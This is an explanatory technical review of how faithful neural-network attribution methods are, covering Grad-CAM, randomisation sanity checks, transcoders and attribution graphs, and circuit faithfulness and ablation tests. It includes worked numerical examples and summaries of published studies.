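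They then made 200 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. To measure how bright each map was in the strip, they treated its values as a vector and divided the vector's length within the strip by its length over the whole map. A uniformly bright map would score 49%. Grad-CAM averaged about 22%, and six related methods ranged from 18.5% to 55.8%. HiResCAM scored 0 because the gradient is zero at the masked positions.

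### Stretching a coarse map

HiResCAM made the opposite mistake on the masked network. Its map was blank over the 61% of the image covered by the 9 masked rows of the stretched grid, although only 24% of the image was invisible to the network. The map was right about the masked grid positions, but each activation depends on a much larger area of the image than the patch it covers after stretching, so the upper 5 rows could still respond to pixels far below them. By this count, 37% of the image looked irrelevant even though it could affect the score.

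The way software fills in the new pixels causes a further error. Suppose two neighbouring positions have contributions of 0 and 8, and each covers four pixels. Copying the values gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 8, 8. Linear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values, gives 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8. Both total 32, but interpolation moves 4 of that to pixels belonging to the position that contributed nothing. Bilinear interpolation, the usual choice, does this in two dimensions. Bicubic interpolation also uses negative weights, which can create false ripples of importance. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) points out that copying at least leaves the coarse grid visible.

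In *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) used images of a square, a triangle and a circle, for which they knew which pixels the map should highlight. The 7 by 7 maps, enlarged to 224 by 224, were the same for all three shapes.

The shapes had already disappeared in the 7 by 7 maps, before the enlargement that Buono and colleagues blame. Bilinear interpolation always turns different coarse grids into different enlarged maps, so if the final pictures are identical, the coarse maps must have been identical too. No interpolation could bring the shapes back, so a better picture needs information from another source.

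Their follow-up, *Attribution Upsampling should Redistribute, Not Interpolate* (2026), adds such information by dividing the image into segments and giving each segment an importance score s. Each coarse position keeps its total contribution and divides it among its own pixels:

pixel's contribution = position's total × e^(s/ε) / (sum of e^(s/ε) over the position's pixels)

A smaller ε makes the division more uneven. If a position's total is 32 and its four pixels have weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1, they get 20, 4, 4 and 4. In tests on simple shapes, the average IoU with the correct map was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for bilinear interpolation. With the true importance scores it reached 0.96, so much of the remaining error came from the segment scores. Here, unlike in the comparison with object outlines, a higher IoU means a better map, because the researchers trained the network to rely on known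 pixels.

On ordinary classifiers, the method lowered an error score called infidelity by factors of roughly 6 to 12,000. Infidelity squares errors, and interpolation makes consistent errors in each position's total. The largest factors are therefore weak evidence that the maps are thousands of times better at locating things.

### Altering the backward pass

Some methods change the gradient as it passes back through the network. Guided Backprop, for example, sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. This produces crisp maps that trace the outlines of objects, but the result is no longer the gradient of the network's output.

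In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, working from the output back to the input, and compared the maps. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together, hardly changed even when every weight was random. A map that outlines a bird equally well in both networks is no evidence of how the trained one recognised it. An edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

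With integrated gradients and input × gradient, the bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the contributions became scrambled. When signs were included, the rank correlation between the old and new maps dropped to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the black background of a handwritten digit gets a contribution of zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape remains visible. Someone looking at a map that ignores signs could easily mistake this shape for something the network had learned.

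Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backprop still assigned positive relevance to most of a digit, even though the label was unrelated to the digit's shape.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many other altered rules, including several versions of relevance propagation, also ignore later layers. They explained why with a proof about rules that pass back only positive shares. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. A map explaining "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and a map explaining "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

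| Layers passed | Cat map | Dog map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the two maps are almost the same. Mixing with positive shares always draws them together. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long enough chain of such layers gives the same map for any starting point, apart from its overall scale. In VGG-16, one such rule gave practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

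Negative shares can prevent this. If one of the two 40% shares were negative, the two sets of relevance would stay at right angles through any number of layers. So the proof doesn't apply to plain gradients or to the basic relevance propagation rule from the earlier section, which keeps negative shares. DeepLIFT was the only altered method that passed their tests, because its positive and negative relevance can influence each other. When they removed that influence, DeepLIFT failed too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that DeepLIFT and the methods that leave gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights.

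*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers another reading, in which these maps represent the input information the network used rather than a score for each pixel. On that reading, a map might still help someone discover that a classifier relies on a watermark. But it can't explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog" if the map looks the same for both.

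### Is the randomisation test fair?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that methods that did badly on the randomisation test could do well on a test that blurred the areas each map ranked highest. In the blurring test, Guided Backprop and several versions of relevance propagation were better than gradients and integrated gradients at finding areas that the prediction depended on.

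One reason is that the randomisation test favours noisy maps. It usually compares maps with a similarity index, and a method passes if the similarity is low. Two maps of random noise have almost no similarity, so a method that produced random dots without using the network would score very well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an unfair advantage.

Randomising the later layers also leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a good map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations tend to stay influential too. Suppose a unit with random weights receives inputs from two equally large groups of neurons, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues derive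 a formula showing that, when the strong group raises the unit's input, the weak group raises it by more at most about 3% of the time.

In networks such as ResNet, skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore have changed little, but a small change would have counted against it in the randomisation test.

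The choice of task also affects whether a method passes a sanity check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed on these images because it highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but not which of two passing methods is better. That is a sensible limit on the test, but the most serious failures still count as failures. A faithful map may keep some of its structure when the later layers change, but in a trained network the map for "cat" shouldn't match the map for "dog". Passing the blurring test doesn't show that a method's maps differ between classes, since blurring the main object would lower the score of almost any class that fits it.

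### Tracing a substitute network

For language models, the map is often an attribution graph, a diagram that Anthropic (2025) used to show how a model's features combine to produce its next word. Researchers trace the contributions through a substitute for part of the network, replacing its MLP blocks with transcoders. These are models trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. The replacement makes it much easier to calculate how much one feature contributes to another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found that, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

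As in RelP, the attention weights stay frozen, so the graph can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. Researchers also add an error term to correct the transcoder's errors. If a block outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 3.5, the error term is 1.5, and it appears in the graph as a fixed quantity with no cause. With these terms included, the substitute gives exactly the network's answer on that prompt however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

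Even a transcoder with no error can work differently from the block it replaces. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a small network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It needs two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists, with a penalty on active features, found the same solution. Olah then repeated one list, with 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else, in the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once, although the original network has no such feature. The penalty favours memorising because it needs only one active feature for this list, while the earlier solution needs three. Such features appeared when there was enough repetition and enough pressure for sparsity.

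A simplified version shows how the substitute would mislead. Suppose the memorising feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes its value to all three outputs, and no other feature is active.

| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

On the repeated list, the outputs match perfectly. But a graph drawn through the transcoder would show each input contributing to all three outputs, even though it affects only its own output. The error becomes visible when the first input changes.

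Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the block's Jacobian, its table of slopes, as well as its output. In this example, the network's slopes are 1 from each input to its own output and 0 elsewhere, while the transcoder's are all 1. Calculating full Jacobians would be very expensive, so the method compares their effects on a random vector v and adds the squared difference to the training loss:

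penalty = average over v of ‖J(block)·v − J(transcoder)·v‖²

In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, though the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and expects difficulties. A transcoder might match the slopes using features that have large weights but are barely active. Real networks also probably store many features across shared neurons, which adds small slopes that a transcoder shouldn't reproduce.

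### Skipping a step

Some attribution graphs use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature found at one layer can write directly to every later layer. This keeps the same feature from appearing repeatedly in the graph, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that these transcoders can also leave out a step of the network's calculation.

The test network decides whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Each input is 1 for true and −1 for false. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs within each pair, and one neuron in the second layer combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder learned a lookup table in the first layer and reproduced the outputs of both layers for all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Ablating the second-layer neuron breaks the real network, but a graph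 drawn through the transcoder would show no calculation in the second layer. A transcoder trained separately for each layer learned the correct two steps.

The training penalty encourages the shortcut, according to a longer account of the same work. The penalty depends on the length of all a feature's output vectors joined together, so an active feature can write to more layers with little increase in the penalty. If a feature writes to nine layers with a strength of 1 each, that length is √9, or 3, whereas nine separate features, one per layer, would have lengths totaling 9.

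In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder produced conflicting graphs of how the model recites the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, with the word's feature connected mainly to the first two layers. The per-layer graph also contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Turning those features down made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model couldn't have memorised. This supports the per-layer graph, but nobody knows the model's true circuit, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph might be correct.

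A reader of the researchers' post argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can always give the same answer and still be different methods. The right standard depends on the question. A lookup table is good enough to predict the answer to one of the 16 inputs, but it gives the wrong prediction for what will happen if someone ablates the second-layer neuron.

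### Changing the map on purpose

A person who controls the training can also produce misleading maps deliberately. In 2019, Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned image classifiers with a loss function designed to make their Grad-CAM maps unreliable, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues recount. A loss of this kind has two parts:

loss = error in the network's outputs + λ × distance from the map the manipulator wants

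The first part keeps the classifier accurate, and λ sets how much the map matters.

In the two-position network with weights of 1 and 1, the score is 6, and Grad-CAM correctly gives 2 on the left and 4 on the right. Suppose we add a second channel whose activations are always 10 on the left and 0 on the right, with weights of 0 and 2. This channel adds 10 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0 to the score on every input, so the network's outputs don't change. But Grad-CAM uses the channel's average weight, which is 1, so it adds 10 to the left. The map becomes 12 and 4, and its brightest area moves from the right to the left.

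HiResCAM would still give 2 and 4, but it has its own weakness. In a network that averages the grid, the earlier layers could learn to swap the two activations, from 2 and 4 to 4 and 2. The average and the score would stay the same, but both methods would now highlight the left. Their maps would be correct for the hidden positions, but the evidence in the photograph would still be on the right.

Maps can also change without any retraining. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and others, who changed the maps by altering images imperceptibly, without changing the predicted label, and by Kindermans and others, who found that many methods give incorrect scores after a constant shift in the input that doesn't affect the prediction. For instance, if a network outputs x and x is 1, input × gradient is 1. If we add 2 to every input and the network then subtracts 2, the output is still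 1, but input × gradient is now 3.

An auditor who receives only a classifier's predictions and maps may be unable to detect such changes, because the predictions are as accurate as before and a manipulated map can look as plausible as the original.

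## How can a summary be tested against the network itself?

Changing a network's activations is a better way to check a summary than looking at predictions and maps. The simplest test is to remove the neurons with the highest contributions. If the output changes a lot, those neurons mattered in some way. But removing enough neurons of almost any kind damages a network, so a large change means little without a comparison, such as removing the same number of random neurons. A small change is also ambiguous, because self-repair may have hidden the effect.

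A test that keeps only the high-scoring neurons and removes all the others is harder to pass by luck, since most small sets of neurons can't produce the right output alone. Changing activations by degrees is an even stricter test if the researcher predicts beforehand how the output will change. If a group of neurons represents Texas, reducing their activations should make the model name the capital of another state, and few wrong descriptions would lead to that prediction.

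Nobody knows the true mechanism of a trained network, so a summary of it could pass these tests and still be wrong. The strictest test therefore uses a network built to follow a known procedure.

### What replaces a removed neuron?

Later layers take a number from every neuron as input, so a removed neuron must still be given a value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 in sentences with a plural subject and 4 in sentences with a singular one, and a dataset has equal numbers of each. There are three common ways to ablate the neuron in a sentence with a plural subject.

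| Replacement | New activation | What it removes | Why the state may be unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the neuron adds | The neuron is never near zero |
| Mean over the dataset | 7 | Whatever varies between sentences | No sentence gives the neuron a 7 |
| Value from a matched sentence | 4 | The difference between singular and plural | The other neurons still have their plural values |

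Zeroing the neuron also removes the 4 units it adds in every sentence, and later layers may depend on them. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing was so disruptive that the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean can hide the neuron's effect. If a later unit responds the same way to any activation above 5, replacing an activation of 10 with a mean of 7 doesn't change that unit's response, and the neuron seems not to matter.

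Patching in an activation from a matched sentence gives the neuron a value it really takes, but the resulting mixture of singular and plural activations may never occur in an ordinary forward pass. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a case in which patching changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway instead of the one that normally carries the information.

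Other replacement values include random noise, the activation from a random input, and a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares this constant with the usual replacements. None of these options guarantees that the network stays in a normal state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three popular kinds of intervention, including a shift along the average difference between two conditions. All three moved hidden vectors further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other, though the models often still behaved as expected.

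The right replacement for an activation depends on the question. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains this with GPT-2 small's name-copying task. Zero ablation suits finding every component involved in the task, including those that make the model output a name at all. Replacing activations with their mean over similar sentences leaves that part of the computation in place and isolates the choice between names.

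### Circuit faithfulness and completeness

Two scores measure whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour. Let m be the output to explain, averaged over test inputs, such as the lead of "are" over "is". Then:

circuit faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

circuit completeness = (m(everything else) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

The researcher ablates every neuron outside the circuit to measure m(circuit), only the neurons in the circuit to measure m(everything else), and all the neurons to measure m(nothing).

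Suppose the full model's lead is 5, and it falls to 1 with every neuron ablated. With only the circuit intact, the lead is 4.6, and with only the other neurons intact, it is 1.4. The faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9 and the completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name. Papers also use "completeness" to mean additivity, which is unrelated to this score.

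Both scores are needed because of redundancy. In the earlier example y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), with a and b both at 1, either neuron is enough to keep y at 1. A circuit containing only a therefore has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But b also keeps y at 1 when a is removed, so the circuit's completeness score is 1, the worst possible unless the rest of the network overshoots the original output.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out neurons that oppose the output. If the circuit's lead in the first example were 6, its faithfulness would be 5/4 = 1.25.

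### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues used these scores to find out how many neurons a language model needs to match a verb to its subject. The sentences followed four templates, from "The parents" to harder cases such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the nearest noun isn't the subject. For each template, they calculated contributions on 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. They selected the neurons with the highest contributions, then tested this circuit on 40 new pairs, replacing every other neuron's activation with its mean.

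Earlier comparisons often treated the numbers in an MLP block's output vector as neurons. Each of these numbers is a sum over all the neurons in the block, and circuits made from them had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made from the neurons' activations. This helps explain why researchers thought neurons were a poor basis for small circuits.

The size of the circuit also depended on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. With RelP, which freezes parts of the network during the backward pass, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, a tiny fraction of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons that Llama 3.1 8B has at every token. RelP also did better than integrated gradients when the researchers calculated contributions without matched sentences,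 whether they then ablated with means or zeros.

The experiment is strong evidence that a few hundred neurons carry most of the difference between singular and plural in such sentences, with the rest of the model in place. It does not establish the broader claim that 200 neurons handle agreement, because attention worked normally throughout, the means preserved whatever the sentences had in common, and the new pairs followed the same templates as the ones used to select the neurons.

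Even a small set of neurons can be connected in complicated ways. Arora and colleagues also started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

### Steering the capitals circuit

In another experiment, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next words. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

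They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the way the descriptions suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model give the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group left the top answer unchanged, even though its neurons had high contributions.

The choice of output may explain this. Suppose a group of neurons adds 1 to the score of each of the five most likely words. The group contributes 5 to their combined score, but removing the group leaves their order unchanged. Other neurons could also have carried the same information, since the "state" group contained only six of the 257. A high contribution to a combined score was not enough to predict whether the answer would change.

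The five successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers chose the neurons by hand and picked a separate factor for each group. A factor of −4 can produce activations the model never reaches on its own.

A test of one "say a capital" neuron is more convincing because the range of activations was modest and the effect recurred across questions. The researchers varied the neuron's activation from zero to twice its normal value, in steps of a quarter, on 50 questions about different cities. On most of them, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

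### Which parts can a model do without?

A good ranking of neurons should also identify the unimportant ones. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven rankings in five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Three used attribution (LRP, integrated gradients, and a combination of the two). The other four used average activation, weight size, weight size multiplied by typical input size (a method called Wanda), and random order.

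They ranked rows of the models' weight matrices. Zeroing a row that calculates a neuron's gate or up value sets the neuron's activation to zero. But the ranking also included rows in attention blocks and rows that calculate an MLP block's output, so it covered more than neurons.

For each ranking, they zeroed the 30% of rows it placed lowest and measured the model's perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction error. Then they restored those rows and zeroed the top 30%. A good ranking should give a low perplexity the first time and a high one the second. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Its second column compares rankings based on 8 and 128 samples of text, with 1 meaning identical order. The last column is the difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities.

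| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity without lowest 30% | Perplexity without highest 30% | Gap in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 1.9 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million | 9.6 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8.32 million | 9.2 |
| LRP and integrated gradients | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million | 10.1 |

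Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so picking among them at random would give a perplexity of 128,256. Removing the rows with the lowest average activation left the model slightly worse than random. Yet the ranking of rows by average activation hardly changed with the text sample, while LRP's ranking changed the most. A ranking can therefore be consistent across text samples and still be wrong about which rows the model needs.

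Eswar and colleagues judge rankings by subtracting one perplexity from the other, which puts LRP far ahead. But models with perplexities of 1.4 million and 8.3 million are both worse than random guessing. Comparing average errors instead puts LRP slightly behind integrated gradients.

A ranking might also do well just by choosing the right layers. To check this, the researchers zeroed as many rows in each layer as the ranking had, but picked them at random. For integrated gradients, perplexity rose from 98 to 1,301, so the choice of rows within layers mattered. For LRP, perplexity fell from 830 to 459, so its advantage over average activation in finding dispensable rows seems to come from the layers it chose, at least in this model.

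Zeroing 30% of a model's rows surely creates unfamiliar states. Eswar and colleagues answer that both sides of their comparison zero the same number of rows, and that random rankings produce no positive gap. This is a good defence of the comparison between rankings, but it doesn't show that any particular row is necessary, and they don't claim it does, because different sets of rows can perform the same function.

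### When the output survives for the wrong reason

Removing neurons from a network can switch on others that were inactive in the original forward pass. So even if the network gives the same output with only a few neurons kept, those neurons may not be the ones that originally produced it.

Let y = a + c, where c = ReLU(1 − a) and a is 1. Then c is 0, and the output of 1 comes from a. If we set a to zero, c becomes 1 and the output is still 1. A search for a small set of neurons that preserves the output could therefore keep c and discard a. c would get a perfect faithfulness score even though it was inactive in the original computation. A completeness test would reveal the mistake, since a alone also gives 1.

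Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that this can happen in a real image classifier, VGG-16. Their search repeatedly removed the active neuron with the smallest estimated effect, until 10% of all neurons remained. Across 1,000 photographs, about 69% of the remaining neurons had started with an activation of zero.

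That search was designed to go wrong, so the 69% figure doesn't show how often ordinary methods fail. But an existing method, which learns how much of each neuron's activation to let through, also had this problem. When it started with every neuron fully on, about 8% of the neurons it selected were originally inactive, and its selection differed even more from the originally active neurons when it started from random settings.

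Selecting neurons by their contribution relative to a baseline of zero avoids the problem, because a neuron with zero activation then has zero contribution. Gated neurons rarely have an activation of exactly zero, so a more general check for language models is to compare the kept neurons' activations before and after removing the others.

Tests of contribution maps have a similar weakness. The usual ones, insertion and deletion, replace part of an image with a plain reference and measure the probability of the class:

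insertion = average probability after replacing the lowest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50% and so on of the pixels

deletion = average probability after replacing the highest-ranked pixels in the same way

A good map should have high insertion and low deletion. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, found out what happens when a computer searches directly for the map with the best insertion score. They also ran the search with a constraint that kept the network's activations close to those on the original image. These are the results for VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs:

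| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Error in last-layer activations | Black images given a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.755 | Not tested |
| Optimized for insertion | 0.729 | 0.185 | 3.619 | 94.7% |
| Optimized with the constraint | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.545 | 0.1% |

The unconstrained search easily scored best on insertion, but its maps looked like noise. It produced maps for most of the completely black images, which contain nothing to explain. The activations on the altered photographs were far from those on the originals, so the network was probably computing the same answer in a different way.

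Zhang and Mcmillan acknowledge that similar activations are only a proxy for using the same route. Their results are better evidence against relying on insertion alone than against using both tests. The unconstrained maps had the worst deletion score of all 16 methods in this comparison, which was a reason to distrust them.

Another test, remove and retrain, trains the network again on the altered images so that missing pixels are no longer unfamiliar. If accuracy stays high without the pixels that a map ranks highest, the map has missed useful information. But the retrained network may have learned to use pixels that the original ignored.

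### Networks with a known mechanism

Hao set the weights of four small LSTMs by hand, so there was no need to guess what the networks used. Two of them decide whether a string of letters contains an a followed at some point by a b, or one of three other such pairs. One of these two counts letters and the other moves between states as it reads, and both always give the right answer.

In the string "aacb", the answer depends on the two a's and the b, so a correct map should highlight these letters and leave out the c. Hao tested ablation of single letters, plain gradients, input × gradient, integrated gradients and LRP. Each method produced an unexpected map in at least one experiment, and the maps for this string sometimes highlighted the c or missed an a.

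People can know the mechanism and still disagree about which map is right. Removing one a leaves the other, so the answer stays the same, and a score of zero for each a is correct if the score is meant to show what removing that a would change. Highlighting the c is harder to defend, but it may be partly an effect of replacing the c with zeros, which don't represent any letter. The second LSTM rewrites its memory at every letter, so the zeros could erase its record of the a's.

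Miller and colleagues found a clear case of this in a tiny transformer built with Tracr, which converts a short program into a transformer's weights. The model's calculation is therefore known exactly. At each position, it outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One of the model's connections supplies only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input.

If a connection carries position information, replacing its activation with the one from another input can change nothing, so the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit under this test. It does count under zero ablation, which sets the activation to zero and destroys the position information. Earlier researchers had used zero ablation to define the true circuit, then evaluated three automatic search methods that used or approximated replacement from other inputs. All three seemed to make mistakes, but they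 found the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both the definition and the search.

### Different tests, different scores

In the original test of the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small, the circuit preserved 87% of the model's lead for the correct name, a measure called faithfulness. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with reasonable variations. The score rose when they ablated connections instead of whole components, in one version to a median well above 100%. It fell when they used activations from another prompt instead of means, and when they ablated at every token instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions. Some variations gave scores below zero.

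The score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. Averaging the leads first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On some prompts, the score reached tens of thousands of percent.

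Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extreme scores often come from the formula. When the model's response is close to zero, dividing by it turns a small error into an enormous percentage. This is a good reason not to treat every extreme score as a circuit failure, but it doesn't explain why the choice of ablation changes the typical score.

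The circuits can also change with the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested three small language models on name copying, subject-verb agreement and choosing a later year. They drew 100 new datasets from each original one, allowing repeated examples, and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in either. The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

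Part of the variation is real, because even the exact effect of a typical connection in GPT-2 small varied between prompts by about half its average size. Gradient estimates of the effect often varied by more than the average, so they added noise.

Changing the settings of the search had even larger effects. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, some settings produced circuits whose overlap with the most typical circuit was less than 0.1. However, many of these circuits had fewer than 30 connections, so a few differences could greatly reduce the overlap. On name copying and agreement, they also gave a different answer from the full model on about 70% of prompts or more, so their disagreement is less worrying than it would be if they worked.

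Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much a circuit changes across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest calling it stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8. Even when a result is stable, researchers still need to test what the neurons do, as the rankings by average activation showed.

A better attribution method can reduce the variation. Wu and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with conductance and searched for circuits in four samples of 1,000 sentences each. The circuits overlapped at least as much as they did with integrated gradients, and they were not noticeably less faithful.

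They also found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement, the templates formed two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Averaging contributions over both groups would mix two mechanisms into one circuit. Méloux and colleagues found a fairly high overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts, but they did not paraphrase the agreement sentences. The high scores of the 200-neuron circuits may therefore not carry over to sentences with a different structure.

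### What a shared benchmark adds

If every research group chooses its own tasks, replacements and scores, a method can look better because its test was easier. *MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives all methods the same tests. One part evaluates methods for finding circuits, and the other evaluates methods for locating a specific concept in a model's hidden vectors.

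For circuits, the benchmark measures faithfulness at many sizes, so a method can't succeed by reporting only its best one. It averages the results in two ways:

CPR = average faithfulness over circuit sizes

CMD = average distance of faithfulness from 1 over circuit sizes

If one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at one size and 1.5 at another, and a second method's circuits score 1 at both sizes, CPR is 1 for both methods. CMD is 0.5 for the first method and 0 for the second, because the first method's circuits don't match the model at either size.

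Arora and colleagues tested RelP on the benchmark's five tasks for Llama 3.1. Its average CMD was 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random circuits and 0.10 for the best version of integrated gradients. Ordinary attribution patching also scored 0.08, so RelP didn't show the clear advantage it has on individual neurons. The benchmark builds circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so its results may not hold for neurons. Attribution patching did worse, scoring 0.15, when activations were replaced with means instead of activations from matched inputs.

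In the part on concepts, *MIB* found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the ordinary dimensions of hidden vectors, while methods trained with labelled examples did better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition built on the benchmark, in which circuits improved when researchers combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable.
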